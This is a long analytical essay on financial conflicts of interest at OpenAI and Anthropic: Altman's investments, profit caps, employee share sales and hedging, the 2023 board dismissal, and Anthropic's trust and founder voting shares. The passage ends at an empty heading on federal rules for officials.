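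Four days after the letter, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to examine OpenAI's documents before any listing. They wrote that Altman "has a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", as quoted in Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*, state officials took an interest because state pension funds and ordinary savers will automatically own OpenAI shares through index funds once it lists, and would bear part of the cost of any self-dealing. The SEC declined to comment.

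Altman answered questions about recusal in court on the same day the attorneys general wrote. Neither letter proves wrongdoing. Both rely heavily on press reports and come from politicians of the same party. But the politicians are asking for the right evidence, since the audit committee's records could show whether anyone at OpenAI ever changed or refused a deal because of Altman's holdings.

Musk's lawsuit was mainly about OpenAI's conversion from a charity into a business. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk brought two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk argued that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had enriched themselves through the conversion. He asked the court to make the defendants, who included Microsoft, pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, to unwind the for-profit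 company, and to remove both men from their posts. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported the conversion, had wanted control for himself, and was now trying to damage a competitor.

By October, Musk's case had neither removed Altman as chief executive nor undone OpenAI's structure as a for-profit company under a nonprofit. The case had little direct bearing on Altman's outside investments, since Musk did not ask for him to sell them. It mainly contributed a list of those holdings and Altman's sworn account of his recusals.

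### Greg Brockman's $30 billion

The obvious comparison to Altman is Brockman, who also co-founded OpenAI and helps run it, but took equity. According to evidence at the trial, his stake was worth about $30 billion, or roughly 3.5% of a company worth $850 billion. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost him about $3 billion, while Altman would lose a tenth of the value of his very small stake.

Altman and Brockman have acted together on the large questions in the public record. If equity strongly influenced decisions, they might be expected to disagree, with Brockman keener on revenue and quicker to release models. Yet both resisted Musk's 2017 demand for a majority of the planned for-profit company, supported building a business to pay for research, and defended the result in court. Brockman's present stake cannot explain their agreement in 2017, because neither man could own OpenAI shares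 then, although Brockman may have expected to receive some. Altman testified that he had wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya" (Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder) over how to divide the equity.

Equity may still make a difference despite this agreement, because Altman may have shared Brockman's views for other reasons, such as ambition or loyalty, or either man may have persuaded the other. According to the House letter, Brockman also holds stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. He therefore has a personal reason to welcome some of the deals that create Altman's conflicts, which makes him a poor independent check on them.

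The public record cannot show whether equity changed either man's decisions. OpenAI announces releases and delays as a company, without saying what each executive recommended. A useful comparison would need recommendations that each man wrote on a series of models before discussing those models with the other. Even then, it would cover only two people, who differ in far more than their shareholdings.

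### A chief executive who answers to no one financially

Critics have often complained about Altman's investments, but in 2024 he and Sarah Friar, the finance chief, reportedly told staff that investors had raised concerns about his lack of equity in OpenAI. A chief executive who owns no shares can waste billions without losing his own money, and outsiders have to guess what motivates him.

The complaint is strongest where Altman owns part of a supplier. Suppose OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million. As owner of a third of Helion, Altman would be about $33 million better off on paper, and would lose almost nothing as a shareholder in OpenAI. If he also owned 7% of OpenAI, he would bear $7 million of the loss and still come out $26 million ahead. For a fraction *h* of the supplier and a fraction *s* of the buyer,

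gain from an overpayment = (*h* − *s*) × overpayment

so OpenAI shares would remove the incentive only if he owned as large a fraction of OpenAI as of Helion. Selling the Helion stake would remove it completely, without giving him a reason to put OpenAI's share price ahead of safety.

When decisions involve AI risk, the public may be best served by a chief executive who does not mind losing shareholders' money. Altman told *Vanity Fair* that OpenAI would put its mission first after going public. If the share price dropped because the company missed its profit targets, he said, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot". A fall would cost him much less money than it would cost Brockman. But the same indifference applies to losses caused by recklessness, which owning shares would give him at least some financial reason to avoid.

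A board can hold a chief executive to account without paying him in shares, because it can dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days after a staff revolt. Many of those staff had equity that depended on the company's survival, so his position rested partly on other people's financial interests, even though he had few of his own there. The nonprofit that oversees him also has a financial interest in the company's share price. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) carries a *New York Times* report on the foundation's wealth, most of which is presumably OpenAI stock.

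Altman's claim that refusing equity destroyed trust is plausible but self-serving, because it attributes public suspicion to his being too selfless. Some of the suspicion came from the Y Combinator interest he left out of his Senate testimony and from the size of his other holdings. If he had disclosed all of these in 2023, his refusal might have earned him more trust.

### The postponed listing

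On 11 September 2026, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not list its shares that year. He said that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as "happy to be able to do that as a private company". Shontell, who interviewed him, added that Altman would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*).

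This looks like a good test of the theory that an executive without shares finds it easier to put safety first. A listing would have let shareholders sell more easily and given OpenAI a new way to raise money. Altman gave it up for the year at almost no direct cost to himself.

The trouble is that OpenAI already had other reasons to wait.

- In December 2025 Altman said he was "0%" excited to run a public company, and Fortune (2025) noted that Friar was already looking at a 2027 listing.
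- OpenAI announced a confidential filing on 8 June 2026, while conceding that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to PitchBook (2026). SpaceX then listed, and by 23 June its shares had fallen 34.8% from their peak.
- Two days later the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* cites worries about the stock market and the company's growing losses.

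Advisers reportedly offered Altman a choice between listing OpenAI sooner at a lower valuation and waiting until 2027 for $1 trillion. He called anything below $1 trillion a nonstarter, according to Quartz (2026). That was nearly $270 billion above the valuation in OpenAI's latest private fundraising. If the report is right, Altman still cared about the company's valuation even though he had declined equity and owned almost no shares. He may have been acting for the shareholders, or he may have wanted the $1 trillion valuation for its own sake.

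The delay is weak evidence about Altman's motives because OpenAI was already likely to wait. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that safety was decisive, and that a delay was 95% likely if it was and 80% likely if it wasn't. Seeing the delay should raise the observer's estimate only to about 54%. Safety concerns had grown sharply by September, after a series of incidents with AI agents and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that week. Those concerns may have settled a decision that was still open, but Altman's words alone are not enough to establish that they did.

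Anthropic's founders, who each held about $20 billion in shares, went ahead with a listing in November, two months after their chief executive called for slower AI development. The contrast with OpenAI fits the theory about equity but is only weak evidence for it, because the companies also differed in their finances and in how investors saw them. Brockman would be a closer comparison, but the public accounts of OpenAI's delay give Altman's view of the timing and not Brockman's.

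Staying private spares OpenAI some pressure from public shareholders, but that alone does not make its models safer, and it postpones disclosure. US rules require a prospectus to describe transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, so the public could learn much more about Helion and the other companies from OpenAI's prospectus. For now, the SEC can read OpenAI's confidential draft, but future shareholders cannot. There is no evidence that Altman delayed the listing to postpone this disclosure.

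A better test would be a decision to hold back a finished model that customers wanted while competitors released theirs. OpenAI would lose revenue for the sake of safety, and a weak stock market could not explain the choice. To learn anything about equity from it, outsiders would also need to know whether Altman and Brockman had made the same recommendation.

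## Capping returns and selling shares

Unlike Altman, most OpenAI staff have accepted a financial stake in the company. OpenAI capped how much these stakes could pay from 2019 until 2025, and it has let some staff sell their stakes.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI (2019) called its new for-profit subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI set the cap for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. It negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. Staff and investors also signed paperwork that stated prominently at the top that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake.

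For an investor, the cap works like this:

payout = the smaller of (uncapped return) and (cap multiple × amount invested)

TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which stops gaining once it has returned $1 billion. A Y Combinator fund invested $10 million, and Altman's small indirect interest in OpenAI presumably came through that fund.

| Uncapped return on $10 million | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives | Investor's loss if the return falls by 10% |
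|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | Nothing | $10 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | $100 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | Nothing |

Until returns reach the $1 billion cap, the investor has the same incentives as any other shareholder. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk in court whether capped profits were compatible with keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. He replied, "It depends on how high the cap is", and said that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was "really a for-profit". Musk is a competitor of OpenAI and has a grievance against it, but he was right that a high cap doesn't change incentives until a company has been enormously successful.

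A cap has more effect on investors who are close to it. Suppose that rushing out a model has an even chance of tripling an investor's return or halving it. An uncapped investor with $1 billion would end up with $1.75 billion on average. An investor with $1 billion whose return is capped at that amount could gain nothing and might lose $500 million, so would prefer the company to wait. If each had only $100 million, both would end up with $175 million on average, and the cap would not make the capped investor more cautious.

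A fixed cap can also make investors impatient. A billion dollars this year is worth more than a billion in ten years, so an investor who expects to reach the cap wants to reach it soon. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that OpenAI's cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. That would reward investors for waiting, but it would also raise a cap of 100 times the original investment to about 620 times within ten years.

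The cap left the nonprofit with an interest in enormous profits. It would receive little until investors and staff had been paid up to their caps, and everything after that. Its directors could not keep that money, but those who cared about what it might fund had a charitable reason to want extreme success.

### What the caps were worth

Court exhibits from the Musk trial give some idea of how much OpenAI's early investors could receive. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* reports that the university's stake had a "target redemption value" of $2 billion, which matches a cap of 100 times the investment. Khosla Ventures and a foundation run by the investor Reid Hoffman each put in $50 million, and the Y Combinator fund and one smaller investor brought the total to $133 million. If all five had the same multiple, together they could have received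 at most $13.3 billion.

Microsoft's multiple was much lower, but it had far more money at stake. It had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was targeting a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times its investment, which is consistent with Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was "single digits now".

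The cap's meaning for employees is less clear. OpenAI's announcement gave no multiple for them, and a multiple of the amount invested has no obvious meaning for people who invested nothing. Employees received profit participation units, each a claim on a share of OpenAI's future profits. Raines explains in *OpenAI isn't selling equity* that staff did not have to buy the units, which vested in equal parts over four years. If OpenAI never made a profit and the holder never found a buyer, the units would be worth nothing.

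Investors were willing to buy staff units despite the cap. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* (Victor and Woo) reported an early sale of these units to investors, and OpenAI used the latest price from such sales to value new grants. An employee could therefore get rich by selling units as the company's valuation rose, even while the company was losing money. The cap affected that employee mainly by lowering the sale price, since buyers would pay less for a unit with limited profits.

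### Why OpenAI removed the caps

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had already promised investors in its $6.6 billion funding round that it would remove the cap within two years.

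Altman gave a different reason in a letter to staff, which OpenAI (2025) published that May. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The argument has some force, because competition tends to reduce profits, and a cap that profits never reach only complicates the company's structure.

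Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* drew the opposite conclusion. If the caps mattered only when OpenAI did extremely well, investors who fought them probably thought such success was possible. They could think it unlikely and still be willing to pay a great deal to remove the caps. The article describes a scenario, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of AGI's value, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that under the caps, but would have about $8.3 trillion as an ordinary shareholder with 27%. Even if this outcome had only a 1% chance, removing the caps would be worth roughly $80 billion to Microsoft.

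Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, disputed that OpenAI needed the change, arguing that a cap of 100 times the original investment did not really limit its ability to raise money. OpenAI had told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance, so this is not good evidence that the caps had put them off.

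The October 2025 restructuring gave everyone with a stake in OpenAI ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation received 26%, then worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant would provide.

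Supporters emphasise that the foundation no longer has to wait for profits above the caps. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, called the new arrangement a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Altman later testified that he could not have done anything to get "much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit" (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026).

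Critics say the foundation received too little for what it gave up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the company, and called the deal the greatest theft in human history. In Korinek's scenario, the foundation's 26% would be worth about $8 trillion, while the old terms would have given it most of the $30.9 trillion. The foundation exchanged a claim on the profits from extreme success for a large holding that is valuable now. OpenAI's leaders had said for years that extreme success was possible, but whether the exchange was a bad bargain depends on how likely that success was.

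The change also matters for staff judgement, because an employee with a valuable holding can now gain from any rise in the share price, however large. Musk's lawsuit did not reverse the change. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that he sued too late, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that he planned to appeal.

### Finding a buyer

Employees who want to limit their financial stake can sell shares, but at a private company they usually have to wait for a tender offer. In December 2024, the Japanese investment company SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share. Fortune (2024) reported that roughly 400 current and former employees were set to benefit, but that only people who had received their stock units more than two years earlier could take part. A researcher who joined in 2023 therefore could not have sold shares in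 this offer, even if they were worried about the conflict of interest.

In a larger sale in October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million because investors wanted to buy more. Someone with $100 million in stock who sold the maximum would still have had $70 million, so a limit like this leaves the largest exposure with the people who have the most stock. The company also decides who may take part, which became important in the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements.

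After a stock-market listing there are plenty of buyers, but staff cannot sell their shares until the lock-up ends. They must then follow the company's insider-trading policy, which Cooley's model prospectus lists among the limits on sales. US law forbids insiders from trading on important nonpublic information, and many listed companies let staff trade only during set periods, often just after quarterly results.

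This is a problem for anyone who wants to sell shares in order to judge a model fairly. The manager who has seen odd test results may know something that would move the share price. Selling before the company publishes it could be a crime, so the manager may have to keep the shares just when owning them is most likely to affect a decision.

### Selling plans and hedges

A pre-arranged selling plan helps with this problem. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b5-1, an employee who has no inside information signs instructions for future sales, such as 5,000 shares on the first trading day of each month. A broker carries them out regardless of what the employee learns later. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days before the first sale, and other staff must wait at least 30.

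In July 2026, Reuters relayed a report that Anthropic was considering making all its employees use such plans after its listing. Usually only top executives and some finance and legal staff use them.

A selling plan commits an employee in advance to selling shares, although its purpose is to prevent insider trading. The employee still has a financial interest in the shares until they are sold. Someone who sells $10 million of stock in four equal quarterly instalments still has $5 million at stake after the second sale, and has a particular reason to want a high price on the next sale date. A plan can also set a minimum price. An employee whose broker may sell only above $100 has a strong reason to want the price to rise above $100, and keeps all the shares if it never does.

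Hedging could work much faster. An employee with 50,000 shares could borrow another 50,000, sell them now, and buy them back later. If the price fell, this short sale would make money, cancelling the loss on the employee's own shares. The employee could do this even while unable to sell those shares.

Companies usually forbid employees from hedging their shares, and so do most lock-up agreements. Hedging defeats the purpose of paying staff in equity and can let insiders profit from bad news. US law also bars directors and officers of listed companies from selling their company's stock short. An employee who hedged more shares than they owned would gain if the company failed, which would be an alarming incentive for someone responsible for a dangerous model.

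Some hedges would make the conflict worse. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a preset price. An employee who owned shares and put options could make a lot of money if a risky release succeeded and lose little if it failed.

### Tax and new grants

Tax can delay a sale, and the effect depends on the type of equity. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide, explains that holders of profit participation units typically pay capital gains tax when they sell. They can postpone the tax by keeping the units, which gives them a reason not to divest.

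Newer staff hold restricted stock units, which may count as ordinary income when an event such as a listing lets them sell the shares. The company often has to sell some of the shares immediately to cover the tax. At the illustrative 30% rate, an employee with $10 million in units would have $7 million in shares left. The employee owes tax on the original $10 million whether or not they sell the remaining shares, so this tax is a poor reason to keep them.

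After an employee sells their shares, new grants can quickly rebuild the stake. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per worker, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). An employee who sold everything and then received that much vested stock each year would have $6 million after four years, even if the share price did not change. Selling each batch as it vested would prevent this, but the employee would still have unvested shares. If they had $4.5 million of those, a 10% fall in the share price would reduce their value by $450,000 before tax.

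### What remains after a sale

Someone who sells shares no longer gains or loses money when the price of those shares changes. The employee who stood to lose $700,000 from a delayed model would lose nothing after selling.

But the seller may still feel grateful or loyal to the company, especially after a $30 million payout. Opinions they formed while they owned the stock may also persist, as the advisers' preferences did after Chen and Gesche stopped paying them a bonus.

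What the seller buys next also matters. Someone who sells Anthropic stock and puts the money into chip makers no longer depends on Anthropic's success, but still benefits from fast AI development. Buying government bonds instead would remove most of that financial interest.

Employees who sell their shares can miss large gains. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion at the time of SoftBank's offer to $852 billion in March 2026, although each share gained less. Employees who expect such growth to continue will see selling as a large sacrifice, even though they receive the full market price.

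### Former staff who still own shares

People who leave a company can keep a financial stake in it. In Fortune's report on the SoftBank offer, Goldman (2024) noted that three Anthropic founders who left OpenAI in 2021 seemed eligible to sell OpenAI stock. Anthropic would not say whether any of its employees were taking part. Coxon, by contrast, acknowledged his OpenAI equity when he left Anthropic.

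Some former staff of AI developers later work in policy, evaluation or research. If they keep their shares, their conflict of interest can become more serious by Thompson's standards, because their new salaries are often lower. Suppose a former OpenAI employee with $5 million in stock advises legislators on a safety law that would reduce the company's value by 10%. The law would cost the adviser $500,000 before tax, which would probably take several years to save on a nonprofit salary.

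The direction of the bias depends on the job. An evaluator with OpenAI shares has a financial reason to be lenient with OpenAI's models, and might have a reason to be harsh on Anthropic's, since a competitor's problems could bring OpenAI more customers.

Readers often cannot tell whether someone quoted about an AI developer owns equity in it. Obsolete quoted two former OpenAI employees, Page Hedley and Todor Markov, on the restructuring without mentioning whether either still had a stake in the company. Hedley had helped organise the campaign against the restructuring. If he owned OpenAI equity, he was opposing a change that would probably have made it more valuable.

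METR's refusal of industry donations keeps its income independent of the industry, but shares that evaluators own from earlier jobs need a separate rule. An evaluation group could ask new staff to sell such shares at the next opportunity and, until they do, keep them off work on the company that issued the shares and its close competitors. Government officials face legal requirements of this kind. Where no rule applies, shareholders could usefully disclose the company's name, the rough value of their shares and whether they have had a chance to sell them. Former employees may have no practical way to sell if a private company excludes them from its tender offers.

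## Boards, trustees and officials who may not hold shares

A company can let employees keep their shares and give its most sensitive decisions to people who own none. OpenAI tried this with its board of directors, and Anthropic does it with a trust. US federal law is stricter, making it a crime for most executive-branch officials to work on matters that affect their own investments.

### OpenAI's rule for directors

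When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control of it. OpenAI allowed only a minority of the directors to hold financial stakes in the company at any one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on payouts to investors and staff, or on other decisions where those groups' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

One such decision was whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. *Non-profit motives*, a press account from November 2023, reported that the board would decide this and that Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. Declaring AGI could therefore have denied Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, access to the most valuable systems. A director with a stake in the company would have had an obvious reason to decide that the latest model was not AGI.

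By then the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. Fortune (2023) reported that none of the six could hold a financial interest, but the stake that Brockman disclosed at the Musk trial fits the 2019 wording better, which let a minority of the board hold stakes. A minority of six is at most two, so if Brockman and Sutskever both held stakes, Altman could not.

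The rule covered stakes in OpenAI but not in companies that did business or competed with it, so it did not cover Altman's outside holdings. D'Angelo ran Quora, whose chatbot app, Poe, was both a customer of OpenAI and a competitor for its users. Someone also had to decide which votes involved a conflict. A payout to investors clearly did, but dismissing a chief executive could be either ordinary management or a serious conflict.

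### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, the three outside directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. An investor told Fortune that investors had received no warning. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did.

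Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing the directors to bring Altman back. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

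*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days after the board fired him. Of the directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors.

The staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' units at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, around three times its valuation early that year. The sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed. Suppose an employee expected to sell $2 million of units and thought Altman's return would raise the chance of the sale from 20% to 90%. His return would then have been worth 0.7 × $2 million = $1.4 million to that employee before tax. Signing the letter carried very little risk, because Microsoft had offered to match employees' pay and nobody who signed had to leave at once. The sale went ahead after Altman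 came back.

In the letter, staff gave reasons unrelated to money. They wrote that the directors had handled the dismissal badly, had produced no evidence for their allegations, and were not competent to oversee OpenAI. Many employees admired Altman or wanted to keep working with their teams. Some later told journalists that colleagues had pressed them to sign. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that staff had heard only two options, Altman's return or the destruction of the company. She said people went along partly because of the coming sale, but also because they cared about their colleagues, feared unemployment and believed in the work.

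The number of signatures helps somewhat in weighing these motives. OpenAI had roughly doubled its staff during 2023, so perhaps half of its employees had been there too briefly to have vested units to sell. In that case, more than 80% of these newcomers must have signed, even if every longer-serving employee did. The sale cannot directly explain the newcomers' signatures, but they did have unvested units, which would also have become worthless if OpenAI had collapsed. And once almost everyone seemed likely to leave, even an employee who didn't care about money had good reason to sign, because there would soon be no team to stay with.

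Money probably made the revolt faster and more nearly unanimous, but the evidence does not show that money caused it. Staff at a nonprofit with no equity might also have rebelled, given how little the directors told them. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. The events of November 2023 are therefore a poor test of whether disinterested directors make better decisions about AI risk.

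OpenAI's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman is evidence about whether directors can enforce their decisions. The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss him, but they could not make 700 employees work for his replacement. *Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes his reinstatement to Microsoft, a "powerful investor-supplier", and to "an irreplaceable labor force". Microsoft and the employees had large financial stakes but no vote. A rule that keeps shareholders off the board does little to limit the influence of people whose cooperation the company needs immediately.

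The 2025 restructuring strengthened the nonprofit's formal position again. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, explains that the nonprofit's board can appoint and dismiss the directors of the for-profit company, whose charter puts the mission ahead of profit on safety and security. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, was pleased that the state attorneys general recognised the conflict between shareholders and the public in such decisions, but regretted that the priority did not also cover lobbying. But staff now own uncapped ordinary shares in a company worth about ten times as much as in 2023. If the directors dismissed a popular chief executive again, employees would have more money at stake.

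### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust two months before Altman's dismissal. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who helped draft the trust described it as a group of experts who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the company's directors. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it wanted "financially disinterested trustees" who would act independently and know about subjects such as AI safety and public policy.

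The trust has five seats, one of them empty at the time of the listing. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in June 2026, and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

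Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees elect four of the company's seven directors, but filling one of those four seats requires additional approval, so they can freely choose only three.

The trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found in early October that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie.

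The phrase "financially disinterested" describes Anthropic's trustees, but the directors they elect may own shares. Listed companies commonly pay outside directors partly in stock, and Anthropic's lock-up terms provide for directors who want to sell. The trustees might elect someone careful and independent who then accumulates a stake over several years on the board. That director's conflict of interest would be far smaller than a founder's, but the director, unlike the trustees, would vote on company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management under the prospectus. If they thought a model too dangerous to release, they could only advise the board or replace directors.

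Trustees without shares can still have other ties to the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge, became a trustee in January 2026 and later stepped down to join Anthropic, as Anthropic announced. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who might want a senior job at Anthropic that comes with equity has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Shah faces a milder version of the same problem, because Anthropic's staff and founders may soon give billions of dollars to global health, his charity's field.

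Some earlier trustees left because of possible conflicts or new jobs. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, quotes the company's explanation that Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, which he heads. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, left in April 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute.

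The people who know most about advanced AI have usually worked for a developer, invested in one or advised a government about it. If Anthropic excludes everyone with such ties, its trustees will depend on its managers to explain the technology. Mowshowitz thinks this has already happened to some extent, and calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Bernanke is about as independent of Anthropic's share price as a trustee could be, but he would probably need expert help to judge whether odd test results justify a delay. The trust could hire its own technical advisers, provided they held no AI shares either.

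### The founders' share

Anthropic's founders have large stakes and considerable formal power. They jointly own a Class F share that has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock does not dilute that percentage.

| Group | Formal power | Financial stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Elect four of seven directors, one with further approval | None |
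| Seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three | About $20 billion each at the offer price |
| Employees other than founders | Class E votes on limited matters | Shares or unvested equity for most |
| Class A shareholders, including staff and founders | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Whatever Class A stock they own |
| Amazon and Google | No general vote | 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock |

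The founders' voting power barely depends on how much stock they own. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote, so all seven could complete their 80% pledge without losing any control. The figure seems to imply that a founder must keep the remaining 2%, which for an average founder is about 4.8 million shares, worth $400 million at the offer price. If so, a founder who wanted to be financially disinterested would have to give up the vote.

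People rarely keep power over a company after giving up most of their financial interest in it. The arrangement has some appeal because founders who had completed their pledges could vote for a costly delay and lose much less than they would today. Outside investors could not punish them for it by replacing the directors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites people familiar with the plan who said Anthropic wanted to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure.

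The founders have not completed their pledges, so for now seven people with more money at stake than almost anyone else hold the controlling vote. Completing the gifts would not remove their other motives, such as status and influence. Those motives might then matter more, and they are harder to measure or give away.

If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. If the founders disagreed about a risky strategy, the decision would therefore fall to investors, whose interest is mainly financial. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. That could be decades away, and the most important decisions about AI may come much sooner.

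### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's original design included a failsafe that let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Before the listing, loops found that the company's charter did not contain this provision and presumed that it was in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would presumably vote through Class E, the special stock for staff other than the founders. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described this stock as a planned way to give staff tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

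Class E carries no economic rights, but the employees who hold it mostly own other Anthropic equity. Suppose the directors chosen by the trust wanted to hold back a model for six months, and everyone expected this to lower the share price by 20%. The trustees would lose nothing. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $2 million before tax, and an average founder would lose about $4 billion. If the dispute led to an attempt to overrule the trust, the people voting would be those with the most to lose from the delay.

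This resembles November 2023, except that staff would vote instead of threatening to resign. A ballot would give them time to hear the directors' case and let them vote against the directors without wrecking the company. Employees also know far more about the models than most outside shareholders do, and many joined because they were worried about AI. Since the trustees choose their own successors, somebody else would need a way to correct them if they became incompetent or gave in to outside pressure. Giving that power to staff is probably safer than giving it to investment funds.

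Directors who hold a formal vote can still face informal pressure, however. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei in December 2026, employees would still be waiting for the lock-up to release most of their shares, much as OpenAI's staff were waiting for the Thrive sale. Anthropic also depends on suppliers for computing power, and they can apply pressure without a vote, as Microsoft could at OpenAI. Zinner describes contracts that set when the company can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, but stresses that the existence of these rights is not evidence that a supplier has ever used them to apply pressure.

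Anthropic could reduce some of this risk by excluding people with large holdings from any vote to overrule the trust on a safety decision. OpenAI's 2019 rule placed a similar restriction on directors. But this would leave very few employees able to vote, and they would mostly be recent hires.

### What federal law requires of officials

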